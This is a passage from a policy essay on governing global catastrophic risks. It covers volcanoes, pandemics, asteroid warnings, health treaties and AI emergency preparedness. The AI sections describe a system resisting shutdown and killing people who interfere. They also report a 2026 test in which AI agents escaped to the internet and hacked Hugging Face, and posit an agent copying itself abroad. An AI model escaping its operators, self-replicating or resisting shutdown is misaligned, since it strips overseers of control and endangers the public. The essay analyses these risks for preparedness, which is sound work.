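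After the smaller loss, nobody needs to starve if governments divert animal feed to people and keep trading. If exporters keep their grain at home, people in importing countries could starve even though the world has enough food. The larger loss is more plausible for a supereruption or a nuclear winter. If the cold lasts a decade, diverting feed and trading will not be enough, and the world will need another source for a fifth of its food.

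Candidate foods for a disaster include seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Nobody has yet fed a whole country this way, and the factories would need power and spare parts during the crisis. Small trials beforehand would be a cheap way to find out which foods could work at scale.

Response is therefore the most effective layer of defence against a magnitude 7 eruption, mainly through work done in advance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count food security as resilience in their asteroid example, but in an eruption its main purpose would be to keep the disaster from becoming a global catastrophe. They admit that the layers have no sharp boundaries.

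Monitoring would give governments more time to evacuate people, ration food and change what farmers plant. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an estimate that a worldwide system would cost $370 million a year and produce economic benefits worth at least ten times as much. Those benefits depend on governments acting on the warnings.

"Build back better" would keep most of its usual meaning. Governments could build larger grain stores, plant more varied crops and move ports and cables away from volcanoes. They might have to wait before rebuilding near the eruption, because *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network* notes that volcanic processes can damage repaired infrastructure months or years after the eruption's climax.

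Food reserves would help after a nuclear war as well as after a large volcanic eruption. Their expense is hard to justify for volcanoes alone, because the next magnitude 7 eruption might be centuries away. The chance of an eruption of that size or larger is about 0.2 per cent a year, while *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites estimates of 0.3 to 3 per cent for an inadvertent nuclear war. Those estimates are very uncertain, and not every nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter.

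### An engineered pandemic

In this case people create the hazard, so governments can make it less likely by tightening laboratory safety, restricting access to dangerous information and trying to stop groups that want to cause mass deaths. But a single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 500 laboratories each had a 0.02 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous pathogen in a given year, the chance of at least one release would be nearly 10 per cent.

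Prevention can also create new dangers. Liu and colleagues point out that AI-assisted surveillance could help catch someone engineering a pandemic, but could also help a totalitarian government find and repress its opponents. Bostrom warns that speculation about extreme risks could become an excuse for oppressive security agencies.

Response is promising because a pandemic starts small. If infections double every four days, a government that acts 20 days late faces 32 times as many cases. If better ventilation and less contact between people lengthen the doubling time to eight days, 100 infections grow to 3,200 after 40 days instead of 102,400. These measures slow the disease whether it came from an animal, an accident or an attack, just as food reserves help against a loss of sunlight whatever caused it.

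However, someone who designs a pathogen can try to defeat the response. A long incubation period would let the infection spread before anyone noticed. Vaccines might fail too. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect people, but a similar change might make a human virus deadlier.

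Resilience depends on some people staying beyond the reach of the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the examples of isolated communities, submarine crews and permanently staffed underground refuges. They also cite an argument that new shelters would add little because isolated people and existing shelters already provide some protection.

Response is probably the most effective approach against the widest range of pandemics, but prevention becomes more important as it gets easier to design a pathogen that spreads unnoticed or evades vaccines. An approach that treated the hazard as fixed would leave out prevention.

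After a pandemic, building back better could mean cleaner indoor air, faster vaccine production and permanent monitoring for new diseases. But governments would need to know where the pathogen came from to fix the original failure. Avin and colleagues distinguish a pandemic that starts because a country spent too little on monitoring animal diseases from one caused by a laboratory escape. The two can spread in the same way but require different reforms. If someone released the pathogen on purpose, the instructions for making it might still exist, and the next attacker could learn from the first attack.

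### An AI system beyond human control

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several classifications that separate loss of control, or "rogue AI", from the malicious use of AI by people. In 2020, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues considered a version of loss of control in which an AI system improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. They called this an "unseen" risk, one that its creators do not recognise. Researchers now routinely list loss of control among the dangers of AI, so it is closer to what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an accident, where people foresee the harm but fail to prevent it.

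The usual measures for reducing vulnerability would work less well against a capable AI system trying to eliminate people, because the system could adapt. Moving to higher ground can protect people from a flood, but an AI system could anticipate where they would hide and learn from each attempt to stop it. Food stores and refuges would help only if the system could not find or reach them.

How much a response can achieve depends on how capable the AI system is. Operators might still be able to shut down or isolate a system that had escaped their control but was not much better than people at planning and hacking. Reducing vulnerability in advance would make this easier. Liu and colleagues list security flaws in widely used computer chips, and software flaws that intelligence agencies know about but leave open. Fixing these flaws would close some of the routes an AI system could use to get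 into power grids and communications. Hospitals and utilities could also keep manual controls that work without a network.

Reducing vulnerability would be little use in the extreme case that Bostrom described in 2002, in which people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator. Nobody knows whether such a machine is possible. If it is, nearly all the protection has to come from prevention, so developers and the institutions that govern them would have to keep people from building or running it until they could control it.

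Prevention therefore helps most against the worst forms of this risk, and response is valuable against the milder ones. The Framework's usual emphasis on reducing vulnerability fits this case less well than the other two, because it would mainly give people more time.

Survival would also not guarantee a chance to rebuild. Bostrom counts a catastrophe as existential if it permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become, even if people stay alive. If an AI system ran the factories, power stations and weapons and resisted every attempt to switch it off, survivors might have no say in what was rebuilt. For this hazard, building back better would have to happen after smaller failures. For example, if a system briefly evaded its operators, the operators could publish what went wrong and fix the cause before giving a more capable system the same access.

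## Voluntary, state-led governance and risks that cross every border

Some measures that reduce global catastrophic risk, such as grain stores, mainly protect the country that pays for them. Others, such as stricter laboratory safety, protect people everywhere, so each government has less reason to pay for them. The fourth premise is that voluntary, state-led coordination can overcome this problem and change the behaviour of those who create the risks.

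### The incentive to let others pay

People can enjoy a public good whether or not they helped pay for it, and it does not run out as more people use it. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, argue that lowering global catastrophic risk is a public good for the whole world, and that future generations would gain the most.

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion either on a flood wall or on a project that lowers a global risk:

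| | Flood wall | Global project, small country | Global project, large country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Losses prevented worldwide | $2 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Country's share of the benefit | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Benefit at home | $2 billion | $0.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Net result for the country | $1 billion gain | $0.8 billion loss | $1.5 billion gain |

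The small country will build the flood wall, even though the global project prevents five times as much loss. The large country gains enough from the global project to pay for it without help.

Small countries could also share the cost. If fifty of them each had 2 per cent of the benefit, each would pay $20 million and gain $200 million. But a country that dropped out would save its $20 million and still gain the $200 million, provided the others carried on. Economists call this free riding, and if every country does it, the project doesn't happen.

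The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) describes a similar problem between generations. If only $3 billion of the $10 billion benefit goes to people alive today, the large country's present residents gain $750 million, less than the project costs. The other $7 billion would go to people not yet born, who cannot vote. In 2012 some governments tried to create a UN ombudsman for future generations, but failed.

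Restraining a country that profits from creating a risk is harder still. Suppose a government expects to gain $3 billion from a dangerous research programme. The programme causes average losses of $20 billion worldwide, of which 5 per cent, or $1 billion, fall at home. The government comes out $2 billion ahead while the rest of the world loses $19 billion. An appeal to the common interest may not stop it. Other countries would have to offer it more than $2 billion or impose a cost greater than that.

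The number of countries that have to succeed also matters. Suppose ten countries each have an independent 90 per cent chance of doing a job. They will almost never fail if one success is enough, but they will fail 65 per cent of the time if all ten have to succeed. Deflecting an asteroid is closer to the first case, since one capable space agency might manage it. Containing outbreaks is closer to the second, because a virus can spread from any country that fails to control it.

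### Governance by hazard

Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey they first published in 2020, mapped the international arrangements for eight hazards and two underlying drivers of risk. They found that governments deal with each hazard separately, usually through several overlapping institutions, and that no central body has the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate the response. Six of the hazards show the pattern:

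| Hazard | Main arrangements | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Non-Proliferation Treaty, arms control agreements, inspections of civil nuclear sites | Almost no preparation for the aftermath of a large war |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | WHO, animal and plant health bodies, Biological Weapons Convention | No inspections under the convention, weak national health systems |
| Climate change | UN climate convention and Paris Agreement | No plan for a rapid response to extreme warming |
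| Asteroids | A UN committee on outer space and two expert groups | Little preparation for an actual impact |
| Supervolcanoes | Networks of scientists and observatories | No organisation in charge, no standard alert levels |
| Solar geoengineering | A few treaties written for other purposes | No binding rules on research or use |

The other two hazards are AI and unknown risks. Coverage is uneven and has little to do with likelihood. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that supereruptions happen about once in 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts once in several hundred thousand years, yet the UN has a committee for asteroids and none for volcanoes. Governments are probably more interested in asteroids because astronomers can prevent some impacts.

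Political attention is uneven across risks too. Boyd and Wilson searched the UN's digital library and found that 67 of 97 mentions of existential risks concerned nuclear war. The count may exaggerate the imbalance, because a UN document can discuss an extreme pandemic without calling it a threat to humanity's existence.

Drivers and vulnerabilities have the weakest coverage. Rhodes and Kemp chose two drivers, inequality and ecological collapse, from a list of factors that contributed to the collapse of past civilisations. No international agreement directly governs inequality of income or wealth. Thousands of agreements deal with the environment, but responsibility for fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus is scattered among them. The survey left out more specific vulnerabilities, such as a country's dependence on one port or one supplier of grain, so the gap is probably wider than the survey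 shows.

Rhodes and Kemp also describe the Sendai Framework as focused on natural hazards and call its mandate for global catastrophes "questionable". This is too harsh a reading of the text, which covers biological and technological hazards of any size. It is a fairer description of practice, since UNDRR excludes even COVID-19 deaths from its main death rate.

### What a framework for all hazards would add

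In the survey, the arrangements for asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war all address the hazard where they can, but leave the aftermath to general disaster management, which Rhodes and Kemp expect to be inadequate. All three hazards could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, but nobody has made the plan for feeding people that specialists in each hazard are relying on.

A framework for all hazards could make someone responsible for that plan. It could also help with risks that nobody has identified yet, since those have no treaty of their own, and it could be used to catch conflicts between policies. The survey, reprinted in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, recommends a coordinating body for the whole UN system if action on one global risk is found to worsen another.

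Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed civil servants from the UK, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, as well as people from business and civil society. They conclude that the interviews support treating the governance of global catastrophic risk as a single challenge. The interviews suggest that officials see some sense in treating these risks together, but they don't test whether a unified approach works better.

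Boyd and Wilson also say that a body for extreme risks should look ahead, gather information in one place, coordinate others, stay out of party politics, and be transparent, adaptable and accountable. National platforms are meant to do roughly the same for ordinary disasters, but they cannot overrule ministries.

A new framework would add little to much of the technical work. WHO already tracks outbreaks, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and astronomers share their observations of asteroids. A second system for any of these would waste money and could cause confusion about whose warning to follow in an emergency.

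Coordination takes resources, and the UN already does a good deal of it. In July 2026, 36 UN entities took part in a meeting of the UN's senior leadership group on disaster risk. According to UNDRR's *United Nations Senior Leaders call for stronger joint action* (2026), they discussed how to pool their expertise as resources shrink, and agreed on priorities such as early warning, resilient housing and finance for prevention. None of these is specific to global catastrophes. The UN Environment Programme is a discouraging precedent. It is supposed to coordinate the UN's environmental treaties but, in Rhodes and Kemp's account, has struggled to do so with the resources it has.

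A narrow framework therefore looks more useful than a broad one. It would cover the consequences that several hazards share, especially the loss of food, and leave detection and prevention to specialists.

### The response to asteroid 2024 YR4

The best example of voluntary cooperation on a global hazard began on 27 December 2024, when a telescope in Chile that searches for asteroids for NASA reported a new one, 2024 YR4. Early calculations gave it a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032.

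Two groups, which governments set up through the UN's committee on outer space, handled the case. The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and research institutes that track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies that could help to deflect one. Romana Kofler, of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, describes what they did in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026):

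- **29 January 2025:** The warning network put the chance of impact at 1.3 per cent. This was above the agreed threshold of 1 per cent, so the UN office notified every member state, for the first time since governments set up the procedure.
- **Late January and early February:** The planning group met. Its own threshold is a 1 per cent chance of impact within 50 years by an asteroid larger than 50 metres. It decided that it was too early to plan a mission and kept watching.
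- **February:** The estimate rose to a peak of 3.1 per cent as new observations came in, then fell. On 24 February it was 0.004 per cent, and the network told governments that the asteroid posed no significant risk for the next century.

At first, astronomers estimated that the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres across. The area at risk ran from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia. Many countries there could not have tracked the asteroid themselves, but they received the same information as the countries with large telescopes. Three centres calculated the odds of an impact independently, which made it harder for anyone to dismiss the warning as one government's opinion.

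Kofler's office is the secretariat of the planning group, so she is writing as an insider, but the dates and probabilities support her view that the procedure worked. Governments had agreed in advance what would trigger a warning and who would send it, so nobody had to argue in January about whether 1.3 per cent was high enough.

The test was still an easy one, because an asteroid of that size could destroy a city but not cause a global catastrophe. The danger also passed within a month, before anyone had to pay for a mission or take a risk on another country's behalf. Trying to deflect the asteroid could have been much more divisive. If a spacecraft didn't push it far enough, the point of impact might move from one country to another. Governments along the path would want a say in whether to attempt a deflection, but only states able to contribute to space missions can join the planning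 group.

Tracking asteroids is also unusually well suited to voluntary cooperation. No country makes asteroids or profits from them, tracking is cheap compared with most defence spending, and a few capable agencies can do most of the work. NASA pays for much of it, much as the large country in the example was willing to pay for the global project alone. Rhodes and Kemp warn that this dependence makes the arrangement vulnerable if a major partner withdraws.

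The Global Challenges Foundation notes that nothing like the asteroid procedure exists for climate tipping points, such as a collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm northern Europe. Rhodes and Kemp suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", under which governments would quickly step up action once an agreed warning sign appeared. The asteroid threshold shows that such a trigger can work. A climate trigger would be harder to design, because scientists cannot calculate the chance of a collapse as precisely as they can calculate an asteroid's orbit. The response would also be far more expensive, and some of the countries that had to act would be large producers of fossil fuels.

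### The International Health Regulations during COVID-19

The International Health Regulations legally bind nearly every country. They require governments to build basic capacities, such as laboratories and disease surveillance, and to notify WHO of events that could become an international emergency. WHO's director-general decides whether to declare one after hearing from an expert committee.

Little beyond that is binding. After declaring an emergency, WHO issues temporary recommendations, which governments are free to ignore. Outside experts can evaluate a country's capacities only if its government agrees, as with the peer reviews in the Sendai Framework. Nobody can penalise a government that breaks the rules.

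Many governments broke the regulations. Sundaram and Mani quote a 2021 article in *The Lancet* by Aavitsland and colleagues, who found that many countries had applied them only in part, did not know them well enough or "deliberately ignored them". Countries mostly made their own decisions about closures, masks and travel. Most restricted travel, and some airlines stopped flying to certain countries before any government told them to.

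Incentives help to explain this. A country that reports an outbreak early gives everyone else time to prepare, but may lose its tourists and export orders within days. Other governments are supposed to reduce that loss by limiting unnecessary travel restrictions, but their voters expect them to close the border. Reporting early and limiting restrictions are both binding obligations, and both require a government to make sacrifices for the benefit of foreigners. Lack of money was another cause. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, compiled by three research organisations, found that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic and that most had not budgeted for the gaps they knew about.

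Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries comply. The committee cannot punish countries that break the rules, and the United States rejected the amendments.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members also spent more than three years negotiating a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part.

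According to the WHO summary that Sundaram and Mani quote, the agreement covers prevention, research in more parts of the world, technology transfer, a trained emergency workforce, funding and supply chains. Under its central bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, and participating manufacturers would in return set aside a share of their products during a pandemic emergency. The target is 20 per cent of production, with at least half of that donated to WHO.

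This bargain directly addresses the incentive problem, because a country that shares samples of a dangerous virus would get something in return. In 2006 and 2007 the system for sharing influenza samples broke down after Indonesia objected that companies were using its samples to make vaccines it could not afford. A promise of vaccines gives a poor country more reason to share than an appeal to solidarity does, provided the country believes the promise.

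Governments could not agree on the details, so they left them for an annex, which they aimed to adopt at the Assembly of May 2026. Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the annex is adopted, and it takes effect only after 60 of them have ratified it. Even on the original timetable, 60 ratifications by the end of 2026 would have been very quick. WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 and took 21 months from adoption to take effect. The Pandemic Agreement is therefore almost certainly not yet binding on any country.

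Once in force, the agreement would leave most decisions with national governments. The text expressly denies WHO any authority to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans. That probably helped win votes, but it also means WHO could not stop a government from hoarding vaccines or reacting late, as many did with COVID-19.

### The emergency platform

A pandemic can be assigned to WHO, but a catastrophe that hit food, power and trade at the same time would involve many agencies, and none would be responsible for the whole. UNDRR's *Global Risk Dialogue*, an online event about the 2023 briefing on escalating hazards, started from the premise that current systems suit events of known frequency and manageable severity but are unfit for global worst cases.

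UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a remedy in 2021 and gave details in 2023. In what he called a complex global shock, he would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others under an "emergency platform", a set of procedures prepared in advance rather than a permanent organisation. The platform would end with the crisis. It could have dealt with the kind of event that the hazard-by-hazard arrangements leave out.

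Governments adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024 without creating the platform. They recognised the need for a more coordinated response to complex global shocks, and the Secretary-General's role in convening governments. But they asked him only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within existing authorities and in consultation with them. They also agreed that armed conflict does not by itself count as a complex global shock, though it can affect several sectors. The UN's definition of hazard also excludes armed conflict, and both exclusions leave it unclear whether a famine after a nuclear war would be covered.

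Some governments objected to the platform even though it would have had no power to give orders. They had reason to be cautious, because a Secretary-General who could declare a global emergency might use that power to interfere in national affairs or take over matters that belong to the Security Council. But they gave up an advantage that the asteroid procedure has. It has a numerical trigger and a named sender, so nobody has to negotiate during the emergency about who may call a meeting.

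### Soft law and binding law

Supporters of voluntary agreements, or soft law, argue that more countries will join if joining carries no legal risk. Critics reply that voluntary agreements cannot restrain the countries that create the danger. Both claims are partly right, but an agreement's effect on incentives seems to matter more than whether it is binding.

| Agreement | Binding? | Checks and penalties | Result |
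|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid warning network | No | None | Worked in 2025 |
| Sendai Framework | No | Governments report on themselves | Wide reporting, mixed progress |
| International Health Regulations | Yes | Voluntary evaluations, no penalties | Many countries did not comply |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | No inspections | Nobody can confirm compliance |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Inspections | Declared stockpiles destroyed by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
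| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Yes | Limits on trade with countries outside it | Ozone layer recovering |

The claim about participation is weaker than it sounds, because some binding agreements also have wide participation. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the International Health Regulations bind WHO's members unless they opt out within a set period. Soft law does not guarantee participation. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a non-binding decision against large-scale geoengineering, but the United States, one of the countries most likely to develop it, is not a party to the convention.

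Soft law has an advantage over treaties in speed and detail. Governments agreed on dozens of activities in the Sendai Framework, many of which they would probably have cut from a treaty. They can also revise a voluntary framework as the science changes. A common list of tasks can help governments that are willing to act but don't know where to start.

A binding treaty without inspections can be nearly as weak as a voluntary one. Rhodes and Kemp found three people working for the Biological Weapons Convention, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation with about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €70 million. When Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of violating the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022, the convention had no inspectors who could examine the accusation. The other parties could not agree on a finding, and the Security Council rejected Russia's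 proposal for an investigation because of the lack of evidence.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states that already had the weapons promised to work towards giving them up, and the other parties promised not to acquire them. Sundaram and Mani point out that the Security Council has enforced only the promise not to acquire them. The five nuclear states are permanent members of the Council and can veto any attempt to enforce their own promise. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans the weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Binding law has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but has not removed the danger from those that exist.

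The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent, but sources explain its success differently. The Global Priorities Project emphasises that countries resisted the temptation to free ride although no central body enforced the treaty. *An Anthology of Global Risk* attributes the success largely to enforcement and to limits on trade with countries that stayed out. The two accounts are fairly compatible, because the parties applied the trade limits themselves. A country outside the treaty would have lost customers, so it would not have gained by free riding. Companies also found substitutes for the banned chemicals, which made the treaty much easier to obey than an agreement to give up nuclear weapons would be.

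The fourth premise therefore holds for some kinds of work and fails for others. Voluntary coordination can be enough for sharing warnings about a hazard that nobody profits from. It can also help countries reduce their own vulnerability, since a government that stores grain or protects its power grid keeps most of the benefit at home. The Sendai Framework is designed mainly for reducing vulnerability in this way, and extending it to global food shortages would not require any government to act against its own interests.

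Restraining those who create a risk may take more than a voluntary framework. In the example of the dangerous research programme, publishing the $20 billion in expected losses could embarrass the government responsible, which might be enough if it had little to gain. Because it stands to gain $2 billion, other countries would probably need inspections and a penalty or payment large enough to change its decision. They would also need the government's consent, unless they could make it worse off outside the agreement than inside.

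## What carries over to advanced AI

Managing the risk from advanced AI means both reducing each country's vulnerability and restraining those who create the risk. Governments have their own reasons to reduce vulnerability. Restraint is harder because a few companies profit from building the most capable systems, while everyone shares the danger.

AI policy has mostly borrowed from fields other than disaster risk reduction. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) draws lessons from nuclear safety, climate change, trade and public health. The UN's scientific panel on AI looks to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. These bodies have not matched AI institutions to the Sendai Framework's four priorities, so the matching here is an inference. A few researchers and one government describe AI in terms of hazards and emergencies, and they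 are named wherever a comparison is theirs.

### What counts as the hazard

Two attempts to apply the vocabulary of risk to AI define some terms differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats a model's capabilities as the hazard, because the same capability can help a medical researcher or someone making a biological weapon. The release of the weapon is the event, and the deaths are the consequence. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* (2023) defines the hazard more broadly, as any dangerous condition that arises from an AI system. It uses "exposure" much as the UN does, but "vulnerability" for weaknesses in the AI system itself, whereas the UN means weaknesses in people and the things they depend on.

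The UN's usage is more helpful to a government. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into the computers of a group of hospitals. The agent's hacking ability is the hazard, and the hospitals on the network are exposed. Their outdated software is a vulnerability, and their staff's ability to work on paper for a week is a capacity. A health ministry with no influence over the developer can't change the hazard, but it can still reduce exposure and vulnerability and build capacity.

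### Understanding the risk

Under Priority 1, governments should assess risks, record losses and share the data. For AI, the assessments are in better shape than the records.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The UN General Assembly has also set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 scientists and other experts. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) documents where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. The panel covers only non-military AI, much as the UN's definition of hazard excludes war.

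The panel also publishes short briefs on new developments. The first covered an incident between May and July 2026, which Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) describes as a hack by AI agents during a test OpenAI had started. The agents reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies three conditions that came together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The third is close to what disaster specialists call exposure and vulnerability, since the agents could have done little harm without a route into someone else's computers.

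Records of smaller incidents are plentiful but hard to interpret. The World Internet Conference cites data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, showing that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Part of the rise must come from wider use of AI and more press coverage. For example, if incidents grew twentyfold while use grew fortyfold, AI would have become safer per use.

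A record of AI incidents on the Sendai model would include the deaths, injuries and financial losses from each one. It would also need an equivalent of population, such as the number of hours AI agents had worked, to turn those totals into rates. UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) offers a possible starting point, although neither it nor the first edition has an entry for AI. It includes general "chapeau" profiles for groups of similar hazards, such as toxic gases. A similar profile for AI would let governments record AI as a cause of losses before specialists had agreed on every type of failure.

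Governments would also have to agree on what a catastrophe is. The first safety policy of the AI company Anthropic defined it as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) found no rigorous justification for these numbers and objected that "directly" excludes cases where AI is only one of several causes. Target A's definition of a disaster death has the same limit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars. The usual threshold for a global catastrophe, 10 per cent of humanity, is more than ten million times as high as 50 casualties.

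Better loss records would help with frequent, moderate harms such as fraud and infrastructure failures, but they would not give the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of losses from one. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel warns that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but may lose the chance to act if they wait until that evidence is conclusive.

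Outside evaluators could provide some evidence earlier by testing models inside the companies before release. In its brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews practices from other high-risk sectors, including independent scrutiny. But as with the Framework's peer reviews, much depends on consent. Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary.

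### Governance and incident reporting

The closest counterpart to the Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

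Attendance was wide on either count, but the main themes in the co-chairs' summary did not include emergencies. They included unequal access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. Incident sharing did come up at another summit that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Dialogue has no equivalent of the Sendai targets, so a government can attend each meeting without showing that anything at home has changed.

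Several jurisdictions have meanwhile gone further than the Framework and set deadlines for companies to report incidents. Zhang and colleagues summarise three sets of rules:

| Rules | Status | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding law | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
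| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, applies from January 2027 | 72 hours for safety incidents |

Under the EU code, developers must also define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass the highest level. Governments rarely get that kind of warning about a new natural hazard.

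California already links AI regulation to disaster management. Reports of critical AI safety incidents go to the state's emergency services office, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that reporting laws rely on a recipient that can work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage. The laws do not specify how the state should do this. If a company told California that one of its agents had copied itself to rented computers abroad, the state's emergency office would have to find people with the knowledge and legal power to respond, some of whom would work for other governments.

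The Framework's national platforms and focal points would also help governments prepare for AI emergencies. At little expense, a focal point could keep a current list of the agencies, developers, data centres and foreign regulators to call, and a platform could settle in advance which ministry leads. Mengesha and colleagues, who do not refer to Sendai, similarly recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and check their contacts with companies and allied regulators.

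The Framework's voluntary approach would be less useful for advanced AI. Where a government already has a legal duty to report within 24 hours, replacing it with a promise to "encourage" reporting "as appropriate" would weaken the existing rules.

### Investing in resilience

Priority 3 covers spending in advance to make people and infrastructure less vulnerable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that research on losing control of AI has concentrated on prevention, and that response and resilience should be planned as well. The paper separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Resilience could make regaining control possible, though still extremely costly, in some incidents where it would otherwise be impossible.

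Gruetzemacher also connects resilience to the decision to shut down data centres or networks to stop an AI system. A shutdown would itself do a great deal of damage, so officials might hesitate. They would be more willing to order one if they knew that food, medicines and electricity would still reach people.

A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose officials receive a warning that an AI system has escaped its operators, and think there is a 10 per cent chance that the warning is correct. If it is correct and they do nothing, the losses will be $500 billion. A shutdown would prevent those losses, but it has costs of its own:

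| | Unprepared country | Prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss from waiting (10% of $500 billion) | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Cost of a shutdown | $80 billion | $20 billion |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Shut down |

Both countries have the same AI system and receive the same warning, but only the prepared country can tolerate the consequences of acting on a warning that is probably false. This assumes the shutdown works, which is doubtful if the system has already spread to other countries.

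The Sendai approach probably fits AI best in building societal resilience. Back-up power and hospitals that can work offline also help in storms and ordinary cyberattacks, so governments do not have to settle how likely an AI catastrophe is before paying for them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) gives societal resilience its own chapter, separate from the one on controlling AI systems.

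UNDRR's leadership has so far emphasised AI's usefulness and its vulnerability to disasters. In an opinion piece, *We can – and must – harness the power of AI*, UNDRR's head, Kamal Kishore, discusses its use in forecasting and emergency response and calls it "no more than a tool to help us do our jobs better". He also warns that AI is becoming critical infrastructure, and that a disaster which disabled data centres could set off failures elsewhere. That is a good reason to protect data centres, but UNDRR's own midterm study had already considered AI itself as a possible source of existential risk.

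### Plans and exercises for AI emergencies

China has made the most explicit link between AI and disaster management. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents next to earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang and colleagues report. Guidance from September 2025 divides the work on AI emergencies into the same four phases that Chinese law uses for other emergencies:

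1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

The last three phases largely overlap with the Framework's Priority 4. However, Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and information security, and that preparation for catastrophes is still underdeveloped.

The UK treats AI as a chronic risk. Mengesha and colleagues think this leaves the National Capabilities Assessment, a government review of whether the country could respond to a crisis, as its only current way to prepare for sudden AI emergencies. In 2026 the assessment covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team looked for faults in the results. No UK body is clearly responsible for working out which capabilities an AI emergency would require.

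Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that starts with 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats that AI makes worse. For each scenario, they ask whether a given government capability would be useful, whether officials could deploy it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. The method does not require estimating how likely a scenario is.

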